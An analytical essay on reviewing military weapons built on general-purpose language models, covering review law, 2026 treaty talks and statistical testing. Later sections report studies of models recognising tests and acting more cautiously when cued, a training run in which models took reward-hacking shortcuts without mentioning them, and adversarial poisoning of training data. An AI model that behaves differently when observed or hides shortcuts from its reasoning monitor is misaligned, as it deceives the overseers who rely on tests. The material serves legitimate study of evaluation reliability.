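An army with five weapons built on models that change monthly would face 60 reviews a year. At two weeks each, that is 120 weeks of work, enough to occupy nearly three full-time lawyers, not counting reviews of other weapons. SIPRI's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews* warned in 2015 that testing autonomous features takes significant money and technical resources. But much of the repeat testing of a language model costs little, because a computer can run the 400 stored orders through a new version overnight and compare its descriptions with the panel's markings. The main expenses are writing the orders, convening the panel, and regularly adding new orders so that the contractor cannot tune the model to the old ones.

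Qualified reviewers are scarcer than money. According to a 2017 SIPRI report that Buchan quotes, reviewers are expected to have a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience. Hardly any lawyer knows all four fields, so a review would need a team. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's weapons-review course, listed in its *Specialised Courses on IHL*, lasts one week. Embedded advisers would come from the same small group, so sending one to a firm would leave fewer people to review its product.

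Advisers may also come to see things as the firm does. In *Did arms firms help shape MoD spending rules*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) reports that Palantir, BAE Systems and other companies influenced the British defence ministry's procurement rules. The report is about purchasing and is not evidence about legal advisers, but it shows that firms take an interest in the rules they must meet. A state could bar advisers from reviewing weapons they had worked on and require a written record of advice that the firm rejected. The record would help the reviewer a great deal, but it would also be a form of oversight, and firms free to decline advice might stop asking for it. Wood and Hamilton's proposal is safest as an addition to an independent review, and dangerous if a ministry uses the adviser's presence as a reason to shorten that review.

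The proposal has a larger weakness for weapons built on general-purpose models. An adviser at the drone's contractor arrives after another company has finished the model's broad training and most of its fine-tuning, with civilian customers in mind and no weapon to discuss with a lawyer. Copeland's informative stage has the same limit. Assaad and Dorsey would have states require proof of compliance before purchase, but a model developer can't prove that its product complies with targeting law in a drone it has never seen. It can supply its test results, give notice of updates and keep an old version running. This problem affects the functional tests least, because they examine what the finished system does, regardless of what the model's developers intended.

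### States that could not follow this model

Smaller states such as Belgium, New Zealand and Norway could run a modest version of lifelong review, particularly if they shared scenarios and test ranges with allies and kept the legal decision for themselves. Belgium reviews every weapon new to its arsenal, and existing weapons when a modification changes their function, according to a 2016 ICRC blog post by one of its officers. New Zealand and Norway sent experts to the Sydney meeting.

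States that import finished weapons could not keep reviewing them if they have no review office, no engineers to question the seller and no order large enough to get access to the model. A country that buys 20 river drones will not persuade a foreign AI company to keep an old version running for it, and it has no defence industry in which to place advisers. Its best course is probably to insist on a drone whose software the seller cannot alter remotely, review that configuration once, and require an operator to confirm every strike. If the model runs on the seller's servers and changes when the seller chooses, the country has nothing stable to review, and its lawyers should advise against buying the drone.

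## The view that reviews need new international rules

A review checks whether a weapon complies with the law that already binds the state, so it can't fill gaps in that law. Suppose the ministries of two neighbouring states each run the 400 test orders on the river drone. Both find that its model writes an unlawful target description 3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for staff officers. One ministry rejects the drone and the other fields it. Both decisions could follow from careful reviews, because no treaty sets a limit on such errors. Neither ministry has to explain its decision, since states keep their findings secret and no international body checks them.

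Advocates of new rules conclude that states must decide together what these weapons may do. They argue that more frequent reviews would not be enough, because a ministry that reviewed the drone every month would still apply its own standard. Austria took this position with other governments in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It asked for legal clarity and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

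### A procedure and a norm

Goussac and Liivoja, who support weapons reviews and helped to write the *Good Practices*, make the most careful version of this argument. In July 2026 they argued that reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. Reviews are essential partly because the law requires them. They also build confidence between states, since military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. A state can build some confidence without publishing any findings, by disclosing when it reviews a system and against what standards. Even so, Britain and Australia describe their procedures publicly, and other states still can't tell what either would accept from a language model.

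Four features of military AI make reviews less effective. The first is breadth. The same techniques are used for targeting, command and intelligence, so a review may have to go beyond IHL. It may need to consider human rights law if forces use the system outside armed conflict, or the law on the use of force if the system informs a decision to act in self-defence. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo illustrates this. The Americans who prepared to board were at war with Iran, not China, so the first legal question was whether they could board at all, which the usual criteria for weapons reviews don't answer.

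The second feature is iterative development, in which suppliers keep changing a system after its review. The third is reliability, where Goussac and Liivoja list much the same weaknesses as Buchan. They add that a model trained on a manipulated dataset, for example, could misclassify targets in ways that ordinary tests would not reveal.

The last of the four features is the role of industry. The state remains responsible for the review, but private developers hold much of the information and expertise. Trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical staff limit how much of it reaches the reviewer. This feature is probably the most serious of the four for a weapon built on a general-purpose model, because the company that trained the model may have a contract only with the firm that sells the weapon and no obligations to the military.

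Goussac and Liivoja think that better methods can reduce all these problems, but they see a more fundamental limit. A review is a procedure that makes a state check whether it is complying with norms, which settle what states may do. A national procedure can't decide for everyone how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of military AI should be off limits, because those are questions about norms.

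A defender of existing reviews could reply that IHL already has many norms, and that lawyers always apply general standards to particular cases. Courts do the same with words like "reasonable". But courts publish their judgments and other courts correct them, so their interpretations tend to converge over time. Weapons reviewers have no appeal court and rarely see one another's work.

Goussac and Liivoja's argument shows that someone other than the individual reviewer has to set the standard. They do not conclude that a treaty is needed, and their argument would also support a shared interpretation of existing law or a standard that a group of allies adopted as policy.

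### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty and has drafted the wording for it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two additions to the text that the UN expert group was then finishing.

One proposed rule would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, against wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police forces would use them, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

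The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon launched while the bus is carrying soldiers might strike it after civilians are back on board.

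Under these rules the river drone could attack a tank or a military bridging vehicle without confirmation, but never a lorry. A reviewer following Buchan might have reached the same result by attaching a condition, but could also have decided otherwise, perhaps because the enemy was moving bridging equipment on civilian lorries. A treaty rule would take that choice away from every party's reviewer. It would also make the reviewer's job easier, since checking that "lorry" is missing from a list of permitted labels is much simpler than judging whether a 3 per cent error rate is acceptable.

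That check is simple only because the drone's recogniser has a dozen labels. Some newer recognisers search for whatever a user describes in ordinary words. If the general-purpose model wrote the descriptions for one of these, it could write one that matched a person, such as "anything carrying a rifle". The reviewer could not prevent this by removing a label from a list, and would again have to test the model.

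The case for banning weapons that target people relies partly on a prediction that machines will keep failing to recognise surrender. Russia, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. If machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, the ICRC's first argument would weaken, but its concern about police forces and armed groups would remain because it does not depend on the weapons' accuracy.

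### Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

Campaign groups broadly share the ICRC's aims. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to adopt the draft text even without a ban on targeting people, and to add such a ban during negotiations. The organisation particularly wanted to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. That would stop the river drone's model from rewriting the target description in flight.

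Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found, concentrated on the draft's clause about weapons reviews. In March, it asked in *Box IV* (2026) for the clause to be made binding. It also objected to testing by "realistic simulations", which it said can indicate how simple, deterministic systems will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. If that is right, the draft's safeguard would fail for weapons that contain a general-purpose model.

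The ICRC's additions and the UN draft cover only autonomous weapons, so they miss most military uses of general-purpose models. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, covers those other uses. It cites reports that American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude built in, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If the reports are accurate, a commercial language model was already contributing to target selection on a large scale, with a person making the decision.

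The briefing calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI, including generative models. States would lift it once they had met several conditions, including predictable and explainable systems and human control that doesn't demand more than users can mentally handle. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, so reviewers lack adequate information. It adds that an army that uses AI to shorten the time for checking targets can't then use lack of time to excuse poor precautions.

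That last argument is strong and needs no new law, because the duty to take feasible precautions already exists. The moratorium is harder to apply because it is unclear whether a recogniser that outlines a tank on an operator's screen is the "basis" of the decision to fire. If it is, the ban would cover narrow systems with years of good test results. If it isn't, an army could probably avoid the ban by describing Maven in the same way.

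### Keeping commercial models out of targeting

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) proposed a narrower exclusion, based on the models' commercial origin. They argued that debate about dangerous uses of foundation models had focused on hypothetical cases and neglected uses that already affected civilians, namely intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets.

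One argument for new rules is that companies train foundation models on enormous collections that include information about identifiable people, and no reliable method prevents that information from contributing to surveillance and targeting. Adversaries can therefore draw on the same capabilities, so selling the models widely also spreads a military technology. The Iran-linked user who tried to track American warships with Claude took a similar route, but relied on public information about ships, not people.

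The other argument is that a foundation model gives an enemy new ways to attack the military system that contains it, and the systems connected to that one. An enemy can publish text online, for example, in the hope that a company will train on it and that the model will then misread a particular phrase or place name. Tests that never use the phrase would not reveal the fault. An enemy can also buy access to the commercial version of a model and practise misleading it for months. The paper concludes that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models.

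The argument bears directly on a review, although it does not start from IHL. Buchan requires engineers to convince the reviewer that a system is secure, and a contractor who licensed a finished model cannot show what went into its training. A state that trained the model itself would at least know the data, choose the training aims and control the updates.

But a general-purpose military model would be just as hard to test as a commercial one, since users could still ask it anything. Few states could afford to build one. Many would probably adapt a model that someone else had released publicly, and would know little more about its training data than about a commercial model's.

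How much a military would lose by excluding general-purpose models also depends on the use. With the river drone, an officer could choose labels from a menu and draw the permitted area on a map, and ordinary route-planning software could handle the wind. The army would lose some convenience, but its reviewer would no longer have to assess the hardest part of the file. An intelligence staff with thousands of reports to read each day would lose much more. Exclusion is therefore most persuasive where the model's output goes straight into a target description, and a reviewer can already impose it there as a condition. Since 2024 the United States has moved firmly toward using these models, so a US exclusion would now mean removing them from systems in daily use.

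### The draft text on reviews

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument and is not a treaty. Its provisions on reviews are cautious.

The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states "should" review autonomous weapons, "in addition to their legal obligations". Its wording is nearly the same as that of Article 36. It adds that states should review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. This provision goes beyond the wording of Article 36 and would clearly cover a new language model in the river drone. The text also encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

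By September 2026 the paragraph on reviews apparently used the stronger "must". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had reworded the text to allow for states' varying obligations. On the last day Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, insisted that each state conducts reviews "in accordance with its own obligations" and that the text creates no new ones, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. On this reading, the text adds no obligations for states outside the Protocol, and the problem of information held by industry remains.

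On 3 September, In den Bosch also removed a paragraph that would have helped buyers. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. The rule on transfers would have mattered most to a country that imports 20 drones and has no review office. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

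The text did make progress on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch recorded on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel themselves have determined, much as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and not a class of objects from which the system picks. The river drone is therefore an autonomous weapon even though an operator normally confirms its strikes, and ordering it to attack lorries near the bank does not change that. Reviewers in different countries can now start from the same definition, and this did not require a treaty.

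### The November 2026 conference

The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the report at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November. According to JURIST, the draft final document they approved gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The states will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished. Because the conference works by consensus, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

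Most states supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, and its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is firmer than JURIST's description of the same count, which includes states "open to negotiating" one. Fewer had committed to a particular text. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 that accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

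The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, according to a post by the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The same post quotes a news report in which campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". There was some progress, since the group's previous mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But the process cannot produce anything binding for reviewers before the end of 2028, more than a year after the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating.

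### Whether a treaty would reach the weapons that matter

As sceptics point out, a treaty would still depend on national reviews. Goussac and Liivoja themselves expect reviews to put into practice whatever rules states agree. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to establish what a drone's software permits, and the next update could change it. Outsiders would also struggle to prove violations. The wreck of a farmer's lorry looks the same whether or not an operator confirmed the strike, so only the army's own records would show whether one did.

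A specific rule would help because it would change what the reviewer has to decide. Blinding lasers and poison are already banned, so the review ends once the reviewer finds the ban. For an autonomous weapon that targets people, each reviewer must now argue from general principles, often against colleagues who want the weapon. A ban on such weapons would put the lawyer in a much stronger position in that argument if the ministry respects the law, but would do little in a ministry that doesn't.

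The more damaging objection is that the states most likely to field these weapons may stay out. Because the Convention works by consensus, supporters must choose between a weak text that includes the United States and Russia and a strong one without them. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines faced the same choice in the 1990s. The Convention's parties agreed only to restrict the mines, so the supporters negotiated the 1997 ban separately. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. A ban on some autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure, and probably sooner, because a party could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one by changing its software.

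A treaty without the major powers would still limit which weapons its parties could buy. To sell to them, a drone manufacturer would need to offer a version that could not attack people or lorries on its own. Small states could insist on that version without testing a language model themselves.

The text that the expert group will carry into 2027 concerns weapons that engage targets without an operator, so it would not cover planning assistants or target lists. An army could comply with it in full and still have a commercial model propose hundreds of targets a day for officers to approve. The proposals that would cover this practice, the moratorium and the exclusion of commercial models, are not in the draft.

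## Whether tests can predict how a general-purpose model behaves

Attaching conditions to a drone's use, having a lawyer re-examine it every month and setting a maximum error rate by treaty all depend on test results. The river drone's results, 12 wrong target descriptions in 400 invented orders, were fictional. Whether a real army could obtain such a figure, and trust it once soldiers were using the drone, depends partly on arithmetic and partly on odd ways language models behave.

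### What a reviewer needs from a test

The reviewer needs to know how often the weapon makes legally relevant mistakes in its expected use, in which conditions it makes more of them, and what it does when it fails. The last point matters because a drone that flies home when confused may have the same error rate as one that attacks the nearest vehicle. Testers can find this out fairly easily for a conventional weapon. They can fire a few hundred mortar rounds and measure how far each lands from the aiming point, and the results will apply to later rounds because the physics is the same.

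A target recogniser is not much harder to test, because a month's footage of traffic along the river will resemble its later inputs. An equivalent test of a general-purpose model would need a sample of the orders that officers will write in a future war, and those orders do not exist yet.

The number of possible orders is not the real obstacle to predicting how a model behaves. Suppose an order contains eight details, such as a place, a time and a type of vehicle, and officers might express each in ten ways. That makes 100 million possible orders, and 400 test orders cover four in a million of them. But pollsters can describe an electorate of 100 million from a thousand voters chosen at random, and a random sample of orders would work the same way.

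The main obstacle is that testers have no list of future orders to sample from. Orders from past exercises are the closest substitute, but officers wrote them for human readers. Once officers get used to the model, they will write shorter orders, reuse phrases that worked last time and refer back to earlier messages. The enemy will also change its tactics, for example by carrying bridging equipment on civilian lorries, which past exercises may not have included. Any estimate of the model's error rate therefore depends on a guess about its future use. An army can improve this guess by having officers fill in a form instead of typing freely, because testers can then generate thousands of randomly completed forms.

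### How many trials it takes

Even with a fair sample of orders, showing that mistakes are rare takes many trials. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of being misled by a lucky run, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the highest error rate that remains plausible after *n* trials without a mistake.

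To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without an error (the exact formula is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). If one error occurs, they need about 4,740 trials to show the same thing. A perfect score on the 400 test orders would show only that the error rate was below about 0.75 per cent, or 1 in 130.

These figures cover only one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, a radio link that is either jammed or clear, and three types of target make 120 combinations. Testing each one separately to the same standard takes 359,400 error-free trials. At one live flight every ten minutes, day and night, the trials would take nearly seven years.

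A good system would still fail many of these tests. If the drone's true error rate were 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate allowed, it would make at least one mistake in about 31 of the 120 combinations. If its rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, it would pass about six combinations by chance. A reviewer who takes each pass or failure at face value will wrongly accept some combinations and wrongly reject others.

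The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 400 orders ten times each, they get 4,000 results but fewer than 4,000 independent trials, because the ten runs of an ambiguous order tend to fail together. Extra runs measure how consistent the model is on those 400 orders, but testers need new orders to learn how it handles others.

### When testers can pool results

Pooling reduces the number of trials. If the error rate is the same in all 120 combinations, 2,995 trials spread across them are enough, or about 25 each. Testers need a reason to believe the rate is the same, and the system's design sometimes provides one. The drone's language model receives only text, so the weather can't affect how it turns an order into a target description unless it changes how officers write. Jamming doesn't affect this task either. That leaves terrain and target type, which make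 15 combinations and require 44,925 trials, or 2,995 each.

Jamming matters for replanning because it is one of the things that make the model write a new plan, and weather matters for the recogniser. Testers can therefore use a separate, smaller set of combinations of conditions for each task. They still need to test the assembled drone, since errors can occur between the parts, for example if the recogniser's software reads a time in a different time zone from the one the model used.

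Unless there is reason to think the error rates are equal across combinations, a pooled result is only an average. If the model makes no mistakes in 119 combinations and gets one order in ten wrong in the last, and forces meet all 120 equally often, the average error rate is 1 in 1,200, which satisfies the limit. About 25 trials in the bad combination would probably produce two or three errors, but they would have a 7 per cent chance of producing none. A brigade that spent a month in those conditions would face an error rate of one in ten. An enemy who discovered the weakness would try to create those conditions as often as possible, so the army can't treat its expected mix of conditions as fixed.

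### What simulation adds

Simulation makes it practical to run this many tests, at least for the language model. At ten seconds an order, one computer could process 359,400 written orders in about six weeks, and 42 computers could do it in a day. An officer marking the resulting descriptions at two minutes each would need almost 12,000 hours, so testers need rules that software can apply, such as a list of labels that must never appear together with certain places.

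A simulator for the whole drone also has to supply the camera images, the wind and the jamming. It can stage scenes that would be dangerous or rare in a live trial, such as a bus driving between two tanks, and repeat them with one detail changed. But it leaves out anything its builders did not anticipate, and few would have anticipated tanks covered in tyres.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition objects that simulations cannot reliably test complex systems, which is a fair objection when a simulator is the only evidence. Testers can check a simulator by flying a few hundred live trials in conditions it also covers and comparing the error rates. If the rates agree, the simulated results deserve some trust for similar conditions, but much less for a different place in a different war.

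### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have run language models through military scenarios, mostly by asking them to act as national leaders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, five on military targets, five on "dual-use" objects such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

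Llama attacked at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, but only the difference between the Llama and Gemini averages is statistically significant. A run contained 252 actions if every country used all its moves. With that total, Llama chose a civilian target about once in 70 actions and Gemini about once in 280.

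Drinkall did not test other wordings of the instructions, and warns that a menu on which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The menu also labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the runs show what models chose when the target was plainly civilian, not whether they would mistake a farmer's lorry for a military one. A reviewer can't apply these rates to another model, let alone to a drone.

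The change over the 14 turns is more useful. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected death toll based on past attacks of the same kind. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test would have missed this. The river drone's model may replan patrols for a week with a growing record of earlier messages as input, so some of its trials should also last a week.

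### Sensitivity to wording and to unfamiliar material

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' answers vary when the facts of a scenario stay the same. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI started with 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that increased the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 responses. The models almost never refused to answer.

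On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. Agreement ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The researchers point out that some of that difference may be appropriate because states have different nuclear doctrines. The effect of adding two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, is harder to defend. They increased DeepSeek's rate of choosing a nuclear option by 8.3 percentage points and those of two other models by about four.

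The benchmark has no correct answers, and the river drone's model would not make decisions about nuclear war, but inconsistent answers are a problem for the drone too. If the model gets a particular order wrong in one run out of ten, a test that runs the order five times will miss the error 59 per cent of the time. Engineers can reduce the randomness setting so that the model gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer may still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

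Jensen and colleagues also reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses, and when they did, they usually proposed a combination of the listed options or attached conditions to one of them. A test with a fixed list of options, like Drinkall's, therefore misses some of what a model would do if it could answer freely.

Testing a general-purpose model on material unlike its training data is difficult because outsiders don't know what the data contained. Testing in other languages is a partial substitute, since companies train most models on far more English than anything else. Jensen and colleagues, who wrote all their own prompts in English, cite an earlier study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An army that writes its orders in Polish or Korean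 should therefore not rely on English test results, even from a close ally that uses the same model.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake of using questions the model has already seen. The researchers published all their scenarios, prompts and responses so that others could check their work. A developer may now train on them, and a future model could then repeat the published responses. An army therefore has to keep its 400 orders secret, as well as add new ones.

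Broad tendencies seem to persist across generations of models more than particular answers do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models escalated simulated conflicts, and a 2025 study that found much the same in 12 newer models. The paper concludes that no current method can verify that a model will not make a catastrophic decision to escalate. Such studies can help a reviewer decide what to test for, but they do not give the error rate of any particular weapon.

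### Models that recognise a test

Tests predict behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

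This measures a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It does not show that a model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, or that it acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models internally distinguish tests from real use even when nobody asks them to. A simple classifier trained on the internal signals of six models separated test prompts from real ones better than chance for every model.

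The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study of openly available reasoning models, in which the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

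In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described five factors as either high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

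The average score fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and it fell for all 20 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.83 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which fact had the largest influence. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, that number fell to eight, and civilian victims had the largest influence on the other 12. The weight on civilian victims hardly changed, so this shift is not evidence of greater concern for civilians. The models mainly gave less weight to success and public support, and they also gave less to the deaths of soldiers.

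Chupilkin notes that the cue was unusually direct and that the results do not show deception. No competent tester would add such a sentence to an order for a drone. But a model can also recognize a test order from an invented town, perfect punctuation and the lack of earlier messages. If models act more cautiously when they notice they are being tested, the weapon will seem safer in the review than it is in use.

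Armies can reduce this risk better than most testers because they control the system around the model. During an exercise, they can insert test orders into the real command software, with the usual standing instructions, tools and message history. They can also compare the model's output in tests with its output in use. If lorries appeared in 3 per cent of its descriptions in tests and 10 per cent on patrol, the army would have to find out why. The cause might be a difference in the enemy's vehicles or the model's response to being tested.

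### What a model's explanation is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is a poor substitute for the technical explanation that Buchan asks for to rule out luck, as an accident at Google shows. A reviewer might still hope to rely on written reasoning when the statistics fall short, because a correct answer looks less like luck if, for example, the model wrote that it left out lorries because of the civilian traffic.

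Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as code that passes the checks but doesn't work. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

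Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. One small run is not enough to establish how common the effect is in commercial models, but it shows that ordinary training can unintentionally cause what a model writes to stop matching what it does. An army that buys a finished model can't tell from the outside whether this has happened.

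Written reasoning can still reveal a fault, for example if the drone's model writes that it is including buses because the order sounded urgent. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the fault is absent. Testers can learn more about what drives the model by changing one feature of an order at a time and seeing how the description changes. Chupilkin used this method to find out which facts mattered, without asking the models to explain themselves. Testers could vary five features of the drone's orders, such as a time limit, a mention of civilian vehicles or the word "urgent", in all 32 combinations. Running each combination ten times would take 320 runs, which a computer could finish in an hour. If "urgent" alone added buses to the target list, the army would know what to fix.

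### What the vendor knows

The vendor has much of the information a tester would want. It knows roughly what text went into the model's broad training and can search that text for a particular test question. It also knows which of its own tests the model failed before release and which of those failures it accepted. But this information doesn't cover how the model behaves in a river drone. According to Buchan, one reason a buyer must do its own review is that it may combine a weapon with equipment the seller never considered. With a general-purpose model, this is normally the case.

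An army that knows a model only through the vendor's documents and a connection to its servers may be unable to reconstruct why the model withheld or altered an output at a critical moment. Wei and Shu (2026) call this "audit asymmetry" in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*.

Classification, which Goussac and Liivoja list among the obstacles to sharing information, blocks sharing in both directions. If the model misreads a secret order, the army can't show the failure to vendor engineers who lack clearance, even though they are best able to find the cause. Vendors' trade secrecy also limits which tests an army can run. Methods that use a model's internal signals to detect whether it recognizes a test need access to the model itself, which commercial vendors rarely give customers. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without that access.

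A contract can't make the vendor know things it has never studied, but it could require the vendor to provide

- the results of its own tests on tasks close to the military one, including the failures;
- a search of the training data for the army's test orders or close copies, carried out by staff with clearance;
- access to the model's internal signals for the army's testers, at a secure site if necessary;
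- a record of the exact model version behind every output, and the right to go back to an earlier version.

Wei and Shu note that guidance on public-sector purchases of AI increasingly recommends version control, rollback rights, vendor documentation and evaluation before a new version enters use. They think contracts alone are not enough, and propose that the state own the software that routes tasks, applies limits and keeps records, with commercial models as replaceable parts inside it. They argue for this design without offering experiments. State ownership of the records would help a reviewer considerably. But Wei and Shu do not discuss a drawback of replacing models, which is that the old model's test results do not carry over to the new one.

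Outside testers may also not be independent, because some of the companies with the necessary skills sell military AI themselves. Scale AI helped build the nuclear benchmark and, according to Drinkall, is also on the team developing Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype that uses language models for planning. The benchmark's data are public, so this is no reason to doubt it, but the army would have reason to choose a different company to test Thunderforge.

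### Whether soldiers are any more predictable

An officer could fairly object that armies don't require recruits to complete 2,995 trials without error. Soldiers misread orders, panic and fire on the wrong vehicle, and armies still field them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that human combatants could count as autonomous weapon systems under the usual broad definition, and regard this as a flaw in the definition.

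The objection is right that the law does not demand perfection of commanders, and a model that wrote fewer unlawful target descriptions than staff officers would be an improvement even if it sometimes failed. But neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues collected answers from people, so nobody knows whether officers who faced the same nuclear scenario five times would agree with themselves more than 43 per cent of the time. However, a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China, which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes, did compare models with people. It found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, though those models are now several generations old.

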